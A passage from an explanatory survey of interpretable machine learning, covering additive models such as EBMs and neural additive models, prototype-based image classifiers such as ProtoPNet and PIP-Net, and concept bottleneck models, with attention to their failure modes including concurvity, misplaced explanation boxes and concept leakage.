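The readmission study was much larger, with 195,901 patients for training, 100,823 for testing and 3,956 features. The finished model had 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to read through, partly because training rotates among the features. *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* (2023) points out that ordinary boosting can ignore a useless feature, but an EBM gives every feature a curve, so 300 features produce at least 300 terms.

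Caruana and colleagues ranked the model's terms for each patient by how much they added to that patient's risk. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the top six terms were three drugs used in chemotherapy, two steroids and a drug for nausea. A doctor could infer that the patient had cancer and was receiving aggressive treatment.

The six contributions add up to 1.54 on the log-odds scale. Caruana and colleagues wrote that they triple the odds of readmission, but e^1.54 is about 4.7. This slip suggests that even experts can misread log-odds. Going from the baseline risk of about 9% to 93% requires a net rise of almost 4.9 in log-odds, and the top six terms account for only about a third of it. The rest comes from the other terms, although Caruana and colleagues say that fewer than a hundred usually matter for any one patient.

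### Curves drawn by neural networks

A neural additive model, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2021, learns each curve with a separate small neural network. Each network takes one feature and outputs one number, and the model adds up these numbers as any GAM does. A plot of a network's output against its feature shows everything the network contributes to the sum, so nobody needs to understand its inner workings.

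Gradient descent trains the networks together by repeatedly adjusting all their parameters to lower the loss. A modeller can therefore add any differentiable penalty to the loss, which is harder with trees.

GAMI-Net adds pair terms and pruning. It fits a network for each feature, removes those that contribute little, uses FAST to choose pairs, fits a network for each chosen pair and prunes again. A final round of training adjusts all the remaining networks. NODE-GAM uses decision trees instead of networks. The trees start with a weighted mix of features, so that gradient descent can train them, and each choice narrows to one feature as training continues. Neural basis models build all their curves from one shared set of basic shapes, which lets them handle large numbers of features.

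These designs offer more flexibility in training but do not necessarily predict better. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, compared NODE-GAM with an EBM on six datasets, using mostly standard settings. When neither model had pair terms, NODE-GAM was no more accurate than the EBM on any of the six.

### Equally accurate models with contradictory curves

An additive model's plots show exactly how it computes its predictions, but it is harder to establish whether they also describe the data. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained nine kinds of additive model on ten datasets. The best four had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866, but their curves often differed.

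The models disagreed most clearly on the Broward County re-arrest data. A spline model showed a strong effect of race, while a variant of the EBM showed almost none. The spline model also showed risk rising steeply with the length of a person's stay in jail, but a third model, which penalises every change in a curve, showed no effect. All three had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745, too close to choose between them on accuracy.

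The greedy EBM variant differed from the standard version only in choosing, at each step, the feature that most reduced the error, instead of taking the features in turn. Strong features therefore absorbed effects that they shared with weaker ones, including race. An auditor who saw a flat curve for race might conclude that the model treated racial groups alike, when it had attributed the difference to other features. Chang and colleagues prefer the standard version for this reason, though they admit that they could not say which model was closer to the true causes. According to the InterpretML documentation, EBMs now include greedy steps by default, so following this advice requires setting the greedy_ratio option to zero.

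Chang and colleagues also argued that models that rely mainly on a few features predict poorly for small groups. Removing race from the standard EBM raised its overall loss by 0.1% but its loss for Asian defendants by 6%. The data included only 31 Asian defendants, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

The models' curves also differed at sudden jumps. In a dataset on deaths in intensive care, the EBM's curve for a measure of lung function dropped sharply at exactly 332. Doctors rarely take this measurement in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The spline could not bend sharply enough to show the drop, so its curve was distorted from 300 to 600. This is a good reason to use trees when looking for errors in data.

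But tree-based models can also produce false jumps. The EBM's curve for blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225, and Chang and colleagues suggested this was because doctors begin stronger treatment at those values. They then replaced the same patients' real outcomes with artificial ones from a smooth spline model. The tree-based models still produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225. At least part of the original pattern may therefore come from the method, so the treatment explanation needs separate evidence.

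Caruana and colleagues reported that their spline model of pneumonia lacked details that appeared in the GA2M, and that its accuracy was closer to that of logistic regression. On the same patients, however, the splines that Chang and colleagues tuned reached an AUC of 0.852, against 0.853 for the EBM. The extra detail in the trees' curves may be real, but it improves accuracy little.

One partial safeguard is to train the model many times on random samples of the data and plot how much each curve varies. When Caruana and colleagues did this with 100 samples, the pneumonia risk appeared to fall above age 100, but the wide error bars there were consistent with no change. These bars measure variation within one method, so they would not have shown that splines and trees disagree. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) changes the training to average the trees instead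 of adding them, to provide a basis for more formal inference.

### Correlated features can trade effects

Suppose a dataset records each patient's temperature twice, with identical readings. One model could add 0.5 to the risk score for a fever on the first reading and nothing for the second. Another could add 3 for the first and subtract 2.5 for the second. Both models make the same predictions, but the second model's curves make a high second reading look protective.

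Statisticians call this problem concurvity. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) define perfect concurvity as the case where a set of curves, not all zero, can be added to a constant to give zero for every person in the data. Adding those curves and that constant to any solution leaves every prediction unchanged. This can happen even when the features have zero linear correlation. For example, if one feature is spread symmetrically around zero and the other is its absolute value, a V-shaped curve for the first can exactly cancel a straight line for the second.

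The remedy that Siems and colleagues propose is to penalise curves whose outputs rise and fall together:

minimise Loss + λ · (average of |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))| over all pairs of features)

Researchers tested the penalty on neural additive models of California house prices. They trained 60 models with it and 60 without, each from a different random start. Without the penalty, the curves for the number of households and the population of a district largely cancelled each other out. With it, both curves became nearly flat, and the importance of each feature varied less from one model to the next. The penalty also raised the typical error on test data by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64.

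The penalty makes each model easier to read, but it does not determine which of two correlated features should be credited with an effect. When the two were identical, the trained model picked either one, depending on the random start, so two runs may produce different explanations. The penalty may also push the effect of race into a correlated feature, which is the problem that Chang and colleagues described. Siems and colleagues left the consequences for fairness to future work.

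### Pair terms can absorb single-feature effects

Pair terms create a similar ambiguity. Suppose a patient's score should rise by one point only if two conditions are both present. A model can put the whole effect in the pair term and leave the two single-feature terms flat, which suggests that neither condition matters alone. If the four combinations are equally common, it can also divide the effect as follows:

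| Conditions present | Everything in the pair term | Baseline + first + second + pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0 |
| First only | 0 | 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1 |

In the second version, each condition raises the score by half a point on average, and the pair term contains only what the single-feature terms cannot express. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that converts any tree-based model into this form without changing its predictions. The algorithm moves the average of each row and column in a pair term's table into the matching single-feature term, and repeats until every row and column averages zero.

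For boosted trees trained on California house prices, the original pair term for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean. Purification corrected this by separating out the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. An EBM needs less correction because it fits the single-feature curves before the pairs, but purification still noticeably changed an EBM's curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appeared in many pairs.

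The purified form depends on how common each combination of values is. Lengerich and colleagues tried weighting all combinations equally and weighting them by their frequency in the data, and the sizes of the effects sometimes changed a great deal. The correct weights are the true population frequencies. Nobody knows these exactly, so someone has to choose the weights, and each choice gives a single purified form.

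### Simpler shapes

A curve may be correct and still too irregular for an expert to check. A monotonicity constraint simplifies a curve by requiring that it never fall, or never rise. InterpretML offers this option for each feature. A hospital could use it to stop the predicted risk of death from falling after age 100. But the same constraint on lung function or blood pressure could hide jumps that reveal filled-in missing values or changes in treatment. It seems wiser to inspect the unconstrained curves first and add constraints once someone has explained the odd parts.

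Koike goes further and limits every term to a single hill or hollow over two features. In BAM, short for bivariate additive model, each term has the form

f = a · exp(−½[(u₁/s₁)² + (u₂/s₂)²])

where a is the height, u₁ and u₂ are distances from the centre along the hill's two axes, and s₁ and s₂ are its widths. The widths can differ on the two sides of the centre, and the axes can point in any direction. Training chooses the two features as well as the shape.

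Koike modelled survival on the *Titanic* with three such terms. The first raises the chance of survival for women in the upper classes, the second lowers it for older passengers in the lower classes, and the third raises it for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, the baseline and the three terms are −0.010, 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. Their total is −1.92, which corresponds to a 13% chance of survival. The second term accounts for almost all of that total.

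On larger problems, BAM's simplicity makes it less accurate. With 15 terms, its error was 27% higher than that of an EBM with pairs on California house prices, and 34% higher on bicycle hire. It still did much better on bicycle hire than an EBM without pairs, because hire depends strongly on combinations of features. Koike did not test whether people understand the hills better than ordinary curves. The hills can also overlap and cancel, and Koike leaves concurvity among them to future work.

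*FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) simplifies single-feature curves. For each numerical feature, it looks for one low and one high cut-off beyond which the outcome is unusually common or rare. It keeps only the cut-offs that pass a statistical test, then learns a weight for each. Every curve therefore has at most three levels, like the points in a risk score but without the rounding. On data from patients with liver disease, the method flagged platelet counts of 137 or lower. Of the patients with counts that low, 68% were in the most advanced stage, compared with 35% of all patients in the data.

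On six datasets, FlagGAM's AUC was between 0.003 and 0.017 lower than that of an EBM without pairwise terms. Its main advantage was that it lost less AUC when values were missing. A missing value triggers no flag, and when Zhao and Welsch deleted half of the values in the test data, FlagGAM's AUC fell by 0.039 on average, against 0.052 for the EBM. This left the two models almost level.

### A curve is not a causal effect

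None of these remedies makes a curve causal. A shape function shows how the model's prediction changes when one input changes and the others stay the same, not how a patient's health would change if a doctor altered that input. Caruana and colleagues warned that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change the other curves, which could not happen if each curve measured a fixed effect in the world. Zhao and Welsch also caution against treating their cut-offs as diagnostic thresholds.

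In the readmission model, a few recent outpatient visits raise the predicted risk of readmission, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lower it. Many patients with that many visits come in once or twice a week for dialysis and receive their regular care at the same time. A hospital manager could easily misread this curve, because scheduling a hundred extra appointments for another patient would lower the predicted risk without giving any reason to expect a better outcome.

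## Can a neural network classify images by comparing them with stored examples?

A shape function makes sense for age or blood pressure, but not for the brightness of a single pixel. For images, researchers have instead revived case-based reasoning, which justifies a decision about a new case by pointing to similar past ones. Radiologists do this when they compare a suspicious shadow with images of known tumours.

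The nearest-neighbour classifier is the simplest model that classifies by comparison with stored examples. It stores the training cases, measures the distance from a new case to each of them, and predicts the most common label among the closest few. A user can look at those cases and judge whether the comparison is fair.

Comparing images with stored examples only works if the distance between two images reflects how similar their contents are, and distances between raw pixels usually don't. For example, an image might have one row of six pixels that alternate between black (0) and white (1). Shifting the stripes by one pixel changes all six values, so the squared distance between the original and the shifted copy is 6. The squared distance from either one to a plain grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, is only 1.5. A nearest-neighbour classifier would therefore match the stripes with the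 grey image instead of the shifted copy. For the same reason, photographs of two different birds against a blue sky can be closer in pixel distance than two photographs of the same bird.

A convolutional neural network replaces the pixels with learned features. It slides small filters across the image, then more filters across the results, and training adjusts the filters until the final output separates the classes. Just before that output, the network has a coarse grid of vectors (lists of numbers), each roughly describing one region. Two red heads in different corners of two photographs should produce similar vectors, so distances between vectors can be more useful than distances between pixels for comparing images.

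### How ProtoPNet makes a prediction

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a classifier based on these distances. An earlier network by some of the same researchers compared whole images with prototypes, which are stored examples or parts of examples. It needed extra components to turn its prototypes back into pictures, and the pictures were not realistic for natural photographs. ProtoPNet instead compares parts of images and takes the pictures of its prototypes directly from the training data.

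The main test used CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species, with each photograph cropped to the bird. The convolutional layers turn a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, or patches. The network also stores ten prototypes per species, 2,000 in all, each a vector of the same length as a patch. For each prototype p, it compares every patch z and keeps the highest similarity:

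similarity = max over z of log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)]

Here ‖z − p‖² is the squared distance between the two vectors, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the score finite when they match exactly. The score is high only for close matches. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.7, 0.1 gives 2.4, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

The score for each species is a weighted sum of the similarities, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head had a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype head of that species, and the wing had a similarity of 4.392 to a prototype wing. The user sees each part of the photograph next to the training image it matched.

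### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

At first, training fixes the weight between a prototype and its own species at 1, and the weights to all other species at −0.5. It then adjusts the filters and prototypes to solve

minimise CrossEntropy + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ [smallest ‖z − p‖² between a patch of image i and a prototype of its own species]

Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ [smallest ‖z − p‖² between a patch of image i and a prototype of any other species]

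The cross-entropy is the logistic loss extended to many classes. The clustering term, Clst, is low when every image has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own species. The separation term, Sep, has a minus sign, so it is low when every patch is far from all prototypes of other species.

At this stage a prototype is only a list of numbers, with no picture to show the user. The next stage, called projection, therefore moves each prototype onto the nearest patch from a training image of the same species. This could change the predictions. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only a little and the right species scores far enough ahead of the others. With ten prototypes per species, the theorem requires a lead of about 14 points, so it gives no guarantee for close decisions. The last stage adjusts only the final weights and pushes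 those linking each prototype to other species towards zero. A species' score then depends mostly on the image's resemblance to that species, rather than on its lack of resemblance to others.

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with the same networks trained without prototypes:

| Underlying network | Accuracy with prototypes | Accuracy without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
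| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

The prototypes lowered accuracy by up to 3.5 percentage points with the four newer networks and raised it with the two older ones. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but a user would then have 6,000 prototypes to consider. The published figures may be slightly too high. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) found in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that the code for ProtoPNet and its successors used accuracy on the test images to guide training, when it should have used a separate set.

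### Fewer prototypes to inspect

Even a single ProtoPNet bases each prediction on 2,000 similarities, more than anyone will read. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) arranges the prototypes in a decision tree called ProtoTree. Each node tests whether one prototype is present in the image. For example, one path identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye.

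Gradient descent cannot train a tree with abrupt yes-or-no branches, so during training every image goes down both branches of each node. The share that takes the "present" branch is exp(−‖z − p‖), where z is the patch nearest to the prototype p. This share is 90% at a distance of 0.1 and 14% at a distance of 2. Each leaf holds a probability for every species, and its weight is the product of the shares along the path to it.

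A tree with nine levels of questions starts with 511 prototypes. Many leaves end up with nearly equal probabilities for all species, and removing them leaves about 202 prototypes. Projection and pruning together changed the accuracy by less than 0.01 percentage points. Users can also follow only the most probable path, which gave the same answer as the full calculation for 99.9% of test images and required 8.3 questions on average.

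ProtoTree classified 82.2% of the birds correctly, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet, but the comparison favours ProtoTree because its underlying network had already trained on a large collection of plant and animal photographs, while ProtoPNet's had trained on general ones. On a dataset of car models, where both started from general photographs, ProtoTree led by only 86.6% to 86.1%.

Having fewer prototypes can make each one harder to interpret. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with drawings of two children who are happy whenever the picture contains a sun or a dog. A network that learns only from the labels "happy" and "sad" could store the sun and the dog as a single prototype and still classify every picture correctly.

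PIP-Net therefore learns which patches look alike before it learns the classes. It makes two altered versions of each training image, using changes that a person would ignore, and assigns every patch a set of probabilities over the prototypes. Training then minimises

−(average over patches of log(z′ · z″))

where z′ and z″ are the probabilities for the same patch in the two versions. The product z′ · z″ is 1 if both versions assign the patch entirely to the same prototype, and close to 0 if they assign it to different ones. A second term requires every prototype to appear somewhere in each batch of images, since otherwise the network could assign every patch to one prototype. Next, PIP-Net learns the classes, using weights that cannot be negative and are mostly zero. The result works like a risk score, in which each prototype present in the image adds points to a few classes.

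Nauta and colleagues also measured each prototype's purity by taking the ten image patches most similar to it and checking how many contained the same annotated part of the bird, such as an eye or a wing.

| Model | Accuracy on birds | Prototypes in the model | Prototypes per prediction | Purity on test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 46% |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 202 | 8 | 14% |
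| PIP-Net with ResNet-50 | 82.0% | 731 | 12 | 65% |
| PIP-Net with ConvNeXt | 84.3% | 495 | 10 | 93% |

ProtoTree has the fewest prototypes and by far the lowest purity, which is consistent with the example of the sun and the dog. Much of PIP-Net's advantage comes from ConvNeXt, a newer underlying network, though PIP-Net also leads with the older ResNet. Purity is only a proxy for whether people find the patches alike, because it depends on annotated body parts.

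PIP-Net only adds up positive evidence, so its scores stay close to zero when it detects no relevant prototypes, and it can leave the image unclassified. A PIP-Net trained on pets, with a threshold that accepted 95% of cat and dog photographs, also accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. PIP-Net records only whether a prototype is present, so it cannot separate classes that differ only in how many times a part appears.

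### When the network's similarity is not a person's

Showing a user two matching patches explains a prediction only if the network matched them for the same reasons the user would. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues tested this on ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) by looking for patches that the network matched but people would not, and the reverse.

In the first test, the researchers started with a photograph of a bird whose head matched a prototype head. They changed the pixels by at most 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale, too little for a person to notice, so that the prototype head would match the bird's stomach instead. The network still named the right species. For 200 correctly classified photographs, they then tried to move each of the five strongest matches to an arbitrary place. At least one attempt succeeded for 99.5% of photographs with one underlying network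 and 93.0% with another. Training on similarly altered images cut these rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% with the first network and from 79.6% to 58.8% with the second.

This result is not very surprising, since carefully chosen noise can fool most neural networks, and it matters less in practice because photographs rarely contain such noise by accident. The second test is more worrying because it used JPEG compression, an ordinary way to shrink image files. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed all the photographs of 100 of the 200 species, with a barely visible loss of quality. They trained ProtoPNets on this mixture, then tested them on photographs with the same pattern of compression and on the originals. As a remedy, they also trained networks on photographs compressed at random, regardless of species.

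| Underlying network | Same compression as in training | Original photographs | Original photographs, after training with random compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 76.3% |

The first two columns differ for only half the species, so accuracy on those species must have fallen by some 60 to 70 points. The networks had learned to recognise them largely by traces of compression. An ordinary network might well have learned the same shortcut, but ProtoPNet's explanations were supposed to expose it. Instead, they showed matching heads and wings and did not indicate that compression mattered. Random compression during training largely solved this problem with little loss of accuracy, but it would not help with a shortcut that nobody had thought of.

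One response is to explain each match. *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) measures how much visual characteristics, such as colour and shape, contributed to it. This is useful, but it adds a post hoc explanation to a model designed to do without one. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of open problems, still lists the meaning of the similarity score as unresolved. It also considers using a language model to describe each match, but warns that the description may not be faithful to what the network computed.

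### When the highlighted patch is not what mattered

The boxes that mark the matching parts are a separate problem. To draw one, ProtoPNet stretches the 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and outlines the highest 5% of values. This assumes that a vector in the top left of the grid describes only the top left of the photograph. But each layer of filters combines neighbouring regions, so the area that can influence a vector, known as its receptive field, grows with every layer. Carmichael and colleagues calculated the receptive fields for the networks in common use and found that in most of them, each vector depends on the entire photograph.

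*Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the marked pixels matter by blacking out up to 2% of each photograph, starting with the pixels ranked most important. If the ranking is right, the similarity score should drop sharply. With ProtoTree's standard method, 98% of the similarity remained on average, almost the same as for randomly chosen pixels (99%). Prototypical Relevance Propagation, from *This looks more like that* (2021), did better, leaving 78%. It traces the similarity score back through the network layer by layer and divides it among the pixels. The standard method did much better on ProtoPNet, where the cropped photographs left less background to mark by mistake.

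Misplaced boxes can make a sound model look biased. When the boxes were drawn with the standard method, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes appeared to show background and almost none of the bird. With relevance propagation, only 0.5% did. ProtoTree's designers had presented one such prototype, a green leaf that separated grey catbirds from black terns, as evidence that their model reveals learned biases. Some of these apparent biases probably came from the way the boxes were drawn.

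Pixels elsewhere in the image can also affect the score when the box is around the bird. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) changed only pixels outside the box, to lower the similarity as much as possible. ProtoPNet's strongest match lost 23.7% of its similarity on average, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%. ProtoTree's strongest match lost only 6.5%, but the model's accuracy fell further, from 82.5% to 70.4%. Because the changes were designed to disrupt the match, the results show that outside pixels can matter, but not how much they matter in an ordinary photograph.

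Sacha and colleagues reduced the problem with little extra computation by covering random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise, which discourages the network from relying on distant pixels. The loss of similarity fell to 5.0%, and accuracy on unaltered photographs rose to 78.6%. They also ran each training image through the network a second time with everything outside the box blanked out, and penalised any change in the similarities. With both measures, the loss of similarity was 1.7% and accuracy was 76.5%, about the same as with neither measure, but training took around 40% longer.

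Carmichael and colleagues changed the network itself. Their model, PixPNet, takes its patches from earlier layers, where each vector depends on a smaller area, and outlines exactly that area. Smaller areas make the explanation more precise but reduce accuracy, here on uncropped bird photographs:

| Average share of the photograph behind each patch | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 75.3% |
| 53% | 79.8% |
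| 70% | 80.1% |
| 100% | 81.8% |

In the most accurate version of PixPNet, every patch still depends on the whole photograph. That version therefore does not fit Carmichael and colleagues' description of PixPNet as the only model of its kind that truly locates parts of objects. Users who want to know that a prediction depended on a specific part, such as a wing, have to use a version that is about six points less accurate.

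Xu-Darme and colleagues concluded that prototype networks of this type are not yet inherently interpretable. A person can follow how the network gets from similarities to a prediction, but the step from pixels to vectors is as opaque as in any other deep network. Rudin and colleagues define interpretable models by their constraints, and ProtoPNet only partly meets that definition because it constrains the final layers but leaves most of the network unconstrained.

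### Removing and editing prototypes

Users could also correct bad prototypes. Chen and colleagues already removed some automatically, namely those whose nearest training patches came from several species, because such prototypes usually show background. For ProtoTree, Nauta and colleagues suggested that a person could replace a bad prototype with a hand-picked patch, but left this for later work.

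A user can remove a prototype from PIP-Net simply by setting its weights to zero. Suppose a prototype showing a patch of water contributes 3 of the 8 points for a species of gull. Removing it lowers that species' score to 5 and can't raise any other species' score, because no weight is negative. Researchers have used this method to correct biases in models that classify X-rays and images of skin lesions.

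The success of such an edit depends on how well the user understands the prototype. Deleting a prototype that responds to both water and grey wings would also remove legitimate evidence. In the compression test, the bias was spread across prototypes that looked like ordinary heads and wings, so a user would have had no reason to delete any of them.

### Accuracy and explanations in recent work

By 2024, prototype models were only slightly less accurate than black boxes on the bird benchmark. Carmichael and colleagues list a ProtoPNet successor that reached 86.1% on cropped photographs, while the best black box in the ProtoTree comparison had reached 87.5% at the same image size. The related model ViT-NeT reached 91.6% with a larger and newer network, but its prototypes do not correspond to training patches, so it has no exact picture to show for each one. On a broader set of 158 kinds of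 object, PIP-Net was 85% accurate, compared with 91% for the same network without prototypes.

Recent papers mostly criticise the explanations. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that prototypes still tend to repeat the same few features. *OPAL* (2026) credits PIP-Net with coherent patches that match specific parts of objects. It argues that prototypes for abstract concepts, rather than distinct parts, make it hard to tell which region a model is using. It also notes that LucidPPN, which separates colour from shape, depends on another network to find the parts of the object first. Both papers propose rival methods.

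*Beyond L₂* (2026) extends abductive explanations to several kinds of prototype network. An abductive explanation is a set of facts sufficient to guarantee the prediction, whereas a list of the strongest matches may leave out something that would have changed the answer. These facts are about the network's vectors, so the guarantee does not show whether a person would see the same resemblance. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, notes that a model can use prototypes to predict without making clear what they mean. Even a model that displays its prototypes may show only that two patches are similar, leaving the user to work out what they have in common.

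## Can a neural network be made to decide through concepts that people can name?

Unlike a prototype network, a concept bottleneck model uses named concepts that people chose in advance, such as "bone spur" or "red wing". It first predicts these concepts, then decides from those predictions alone. Researchers had built such models by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a simple way to convert a modern network, which is to resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept and train each unit to match its concept.

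### Three ways to train the two stages

Let g be the part of the network that turns an image x into concepts c, and f the part that turns concepts into a label y. The prediction is f(g(x)). Training requires a label and a value for each concept for every image, but prediction requires only the image.

Independent training fits g to the images and f to the true concept values, without any contact between them. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f to g's predictions, mistakes included. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

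Σᵢ [ Loss(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ Loss(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

where λ sets how much the concepts matter relative to the label. With λ near zero this is an ordinary network, and with a very large λ it approaches sequential training.

Koh and colleagues tried all three on 36,369 knee X-rays and on the 200 bird species used to test prototype networks. The knee model predicts ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then grades arthritis from 0 to 3. The bird model predicts 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. For the knees, the table gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives large mistakes more weight.

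| Training | Knees: error in grade | Birds: species wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On the bird task, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than six with the other two methods. The bird models got about 3% of the concepts wrong, compared with 9% when Koh and colleagues tried to read the same concepts out of an ordinary network after training.

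Concepts also helped when the backgrounds of the images changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the joint model 48.2%. The joint model probably did better because many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the concept isn't tied to a single background.

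### Correcting a concept

A user who disagrees with a predicted concept can overwrite it. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can set that concept to "absent" and f recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this with recorded concept values instead of a live expert. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird model also became substantially more accurate, but only after corrections to several groups of concepts.

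These figures are optimistic. In the bird experiment, the simulated expert never made a mistake, and all birds of a species had the same concept values. In the knee experiment, radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade, so each correction reveals part of the grade.

The benefit of correcting concepts also depended on how the model was trained. With all ten knee concepts corrected, the independent model was the most accurate, because its f had learned from true values. A joint model with λ at only 0.01 became slightly worse when true values replaced its own, evidently because its "bone spur" unit had come to represent something other than bone spurs.

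### How hidden information gets through

Suppose a jointly trained model outputs 0.73 for "bone spur" when arthritis is severe and 0.71 when it is mild. A reader takes both numbers to mean that a bone spur is likely, but f, which predicts the grade from the concepts, can use the difference to tell the grades apart. The unit then passes on information that the concept's name doesn't describe, which researchers call leakage.

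Joint training encourages leakage because it rewards g for anything that helps predict the label. An early paper, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), therefore suggested training g without the label. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that leakage can still occur. Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were therefore always false and gave no information about the task, so a model using them should have been right 50% of the time. They trained the concept network first, froze it, and trained a second network on its two probabilities. The second network was right 69% of the time.

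The probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how far the image lies from the network's boundary between 4s and other digits, and this distance varies with the digit's shape. The "is a 4" output had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images differ. An image's position along that direction is enough to classify the digit as odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label is "yes" when at least two of three unrelated concepts are true. Someone who knows only two of the concepts has to guess when those two differ, which is half the time, so the best possible AUC is 0.875. A jointly trained model with units for only those two concepts reached 0.999, so its units must also have carried information about the third. Each unit did predict the third concept, with an AUC of about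 0.75.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where c is the yes-or-no version of the concepts, ĉ their probabilities, and H the entropy that remains in the label y. In the three-concept example, knowing two concepts leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average. A model that predicts almost perfectly leaves almost none, so its leakage is close to half a bit.

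Leakage also distorts what people learn from a model. In an example from Mahinpei and colleagues, a unit named "increased tremors" strongly predicts Parkinson's disease, but this doesn't show that tremors themselves are closely related to the disease in the data.

### What the remedies cost

Rounding every concept to yes or no removes codes such as 0.73 and 0.71. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) counts models with rounded, separately trained concepts as free of leakage by definition. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless yes-or-no concepts, defined by random boundaries, captured a surprising amount of information about the digits. Each answer shows only which side of a boundary an image is on, but several answers together narrow down its position.

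Independent training prevents f from learning a code because f is trained only on true values. With the full set of bird concepts, it was about four points less accurate than joint training. The loss is much larger with a short list of concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports that an independently trained model with only 22 bird concepts classified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while a model with 500 unnamed units in addition to those 22 concepts reached 73.3%.

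Such unnamed units form a side channel, a route from the image to the decision that bypasses the concepts. The danger is that f will rely on the side channel and ignore the concepts, so that correcting them has no effect. Espinosa Zarlenga's solution adds a second loss to the training:

average of Loss(f(g(x) with the true concepts inserted), y)

The easiest way to reduce this additional loss is to use the inserted concepts and reserve the unnamed units for information the concepts miss. With the loss added, corrections improved the predictions again. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species with those of the independent model. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, close to the 4.5 that matched between two independent models trained from different random starts. Without the additional loss, only 2.0 matched.

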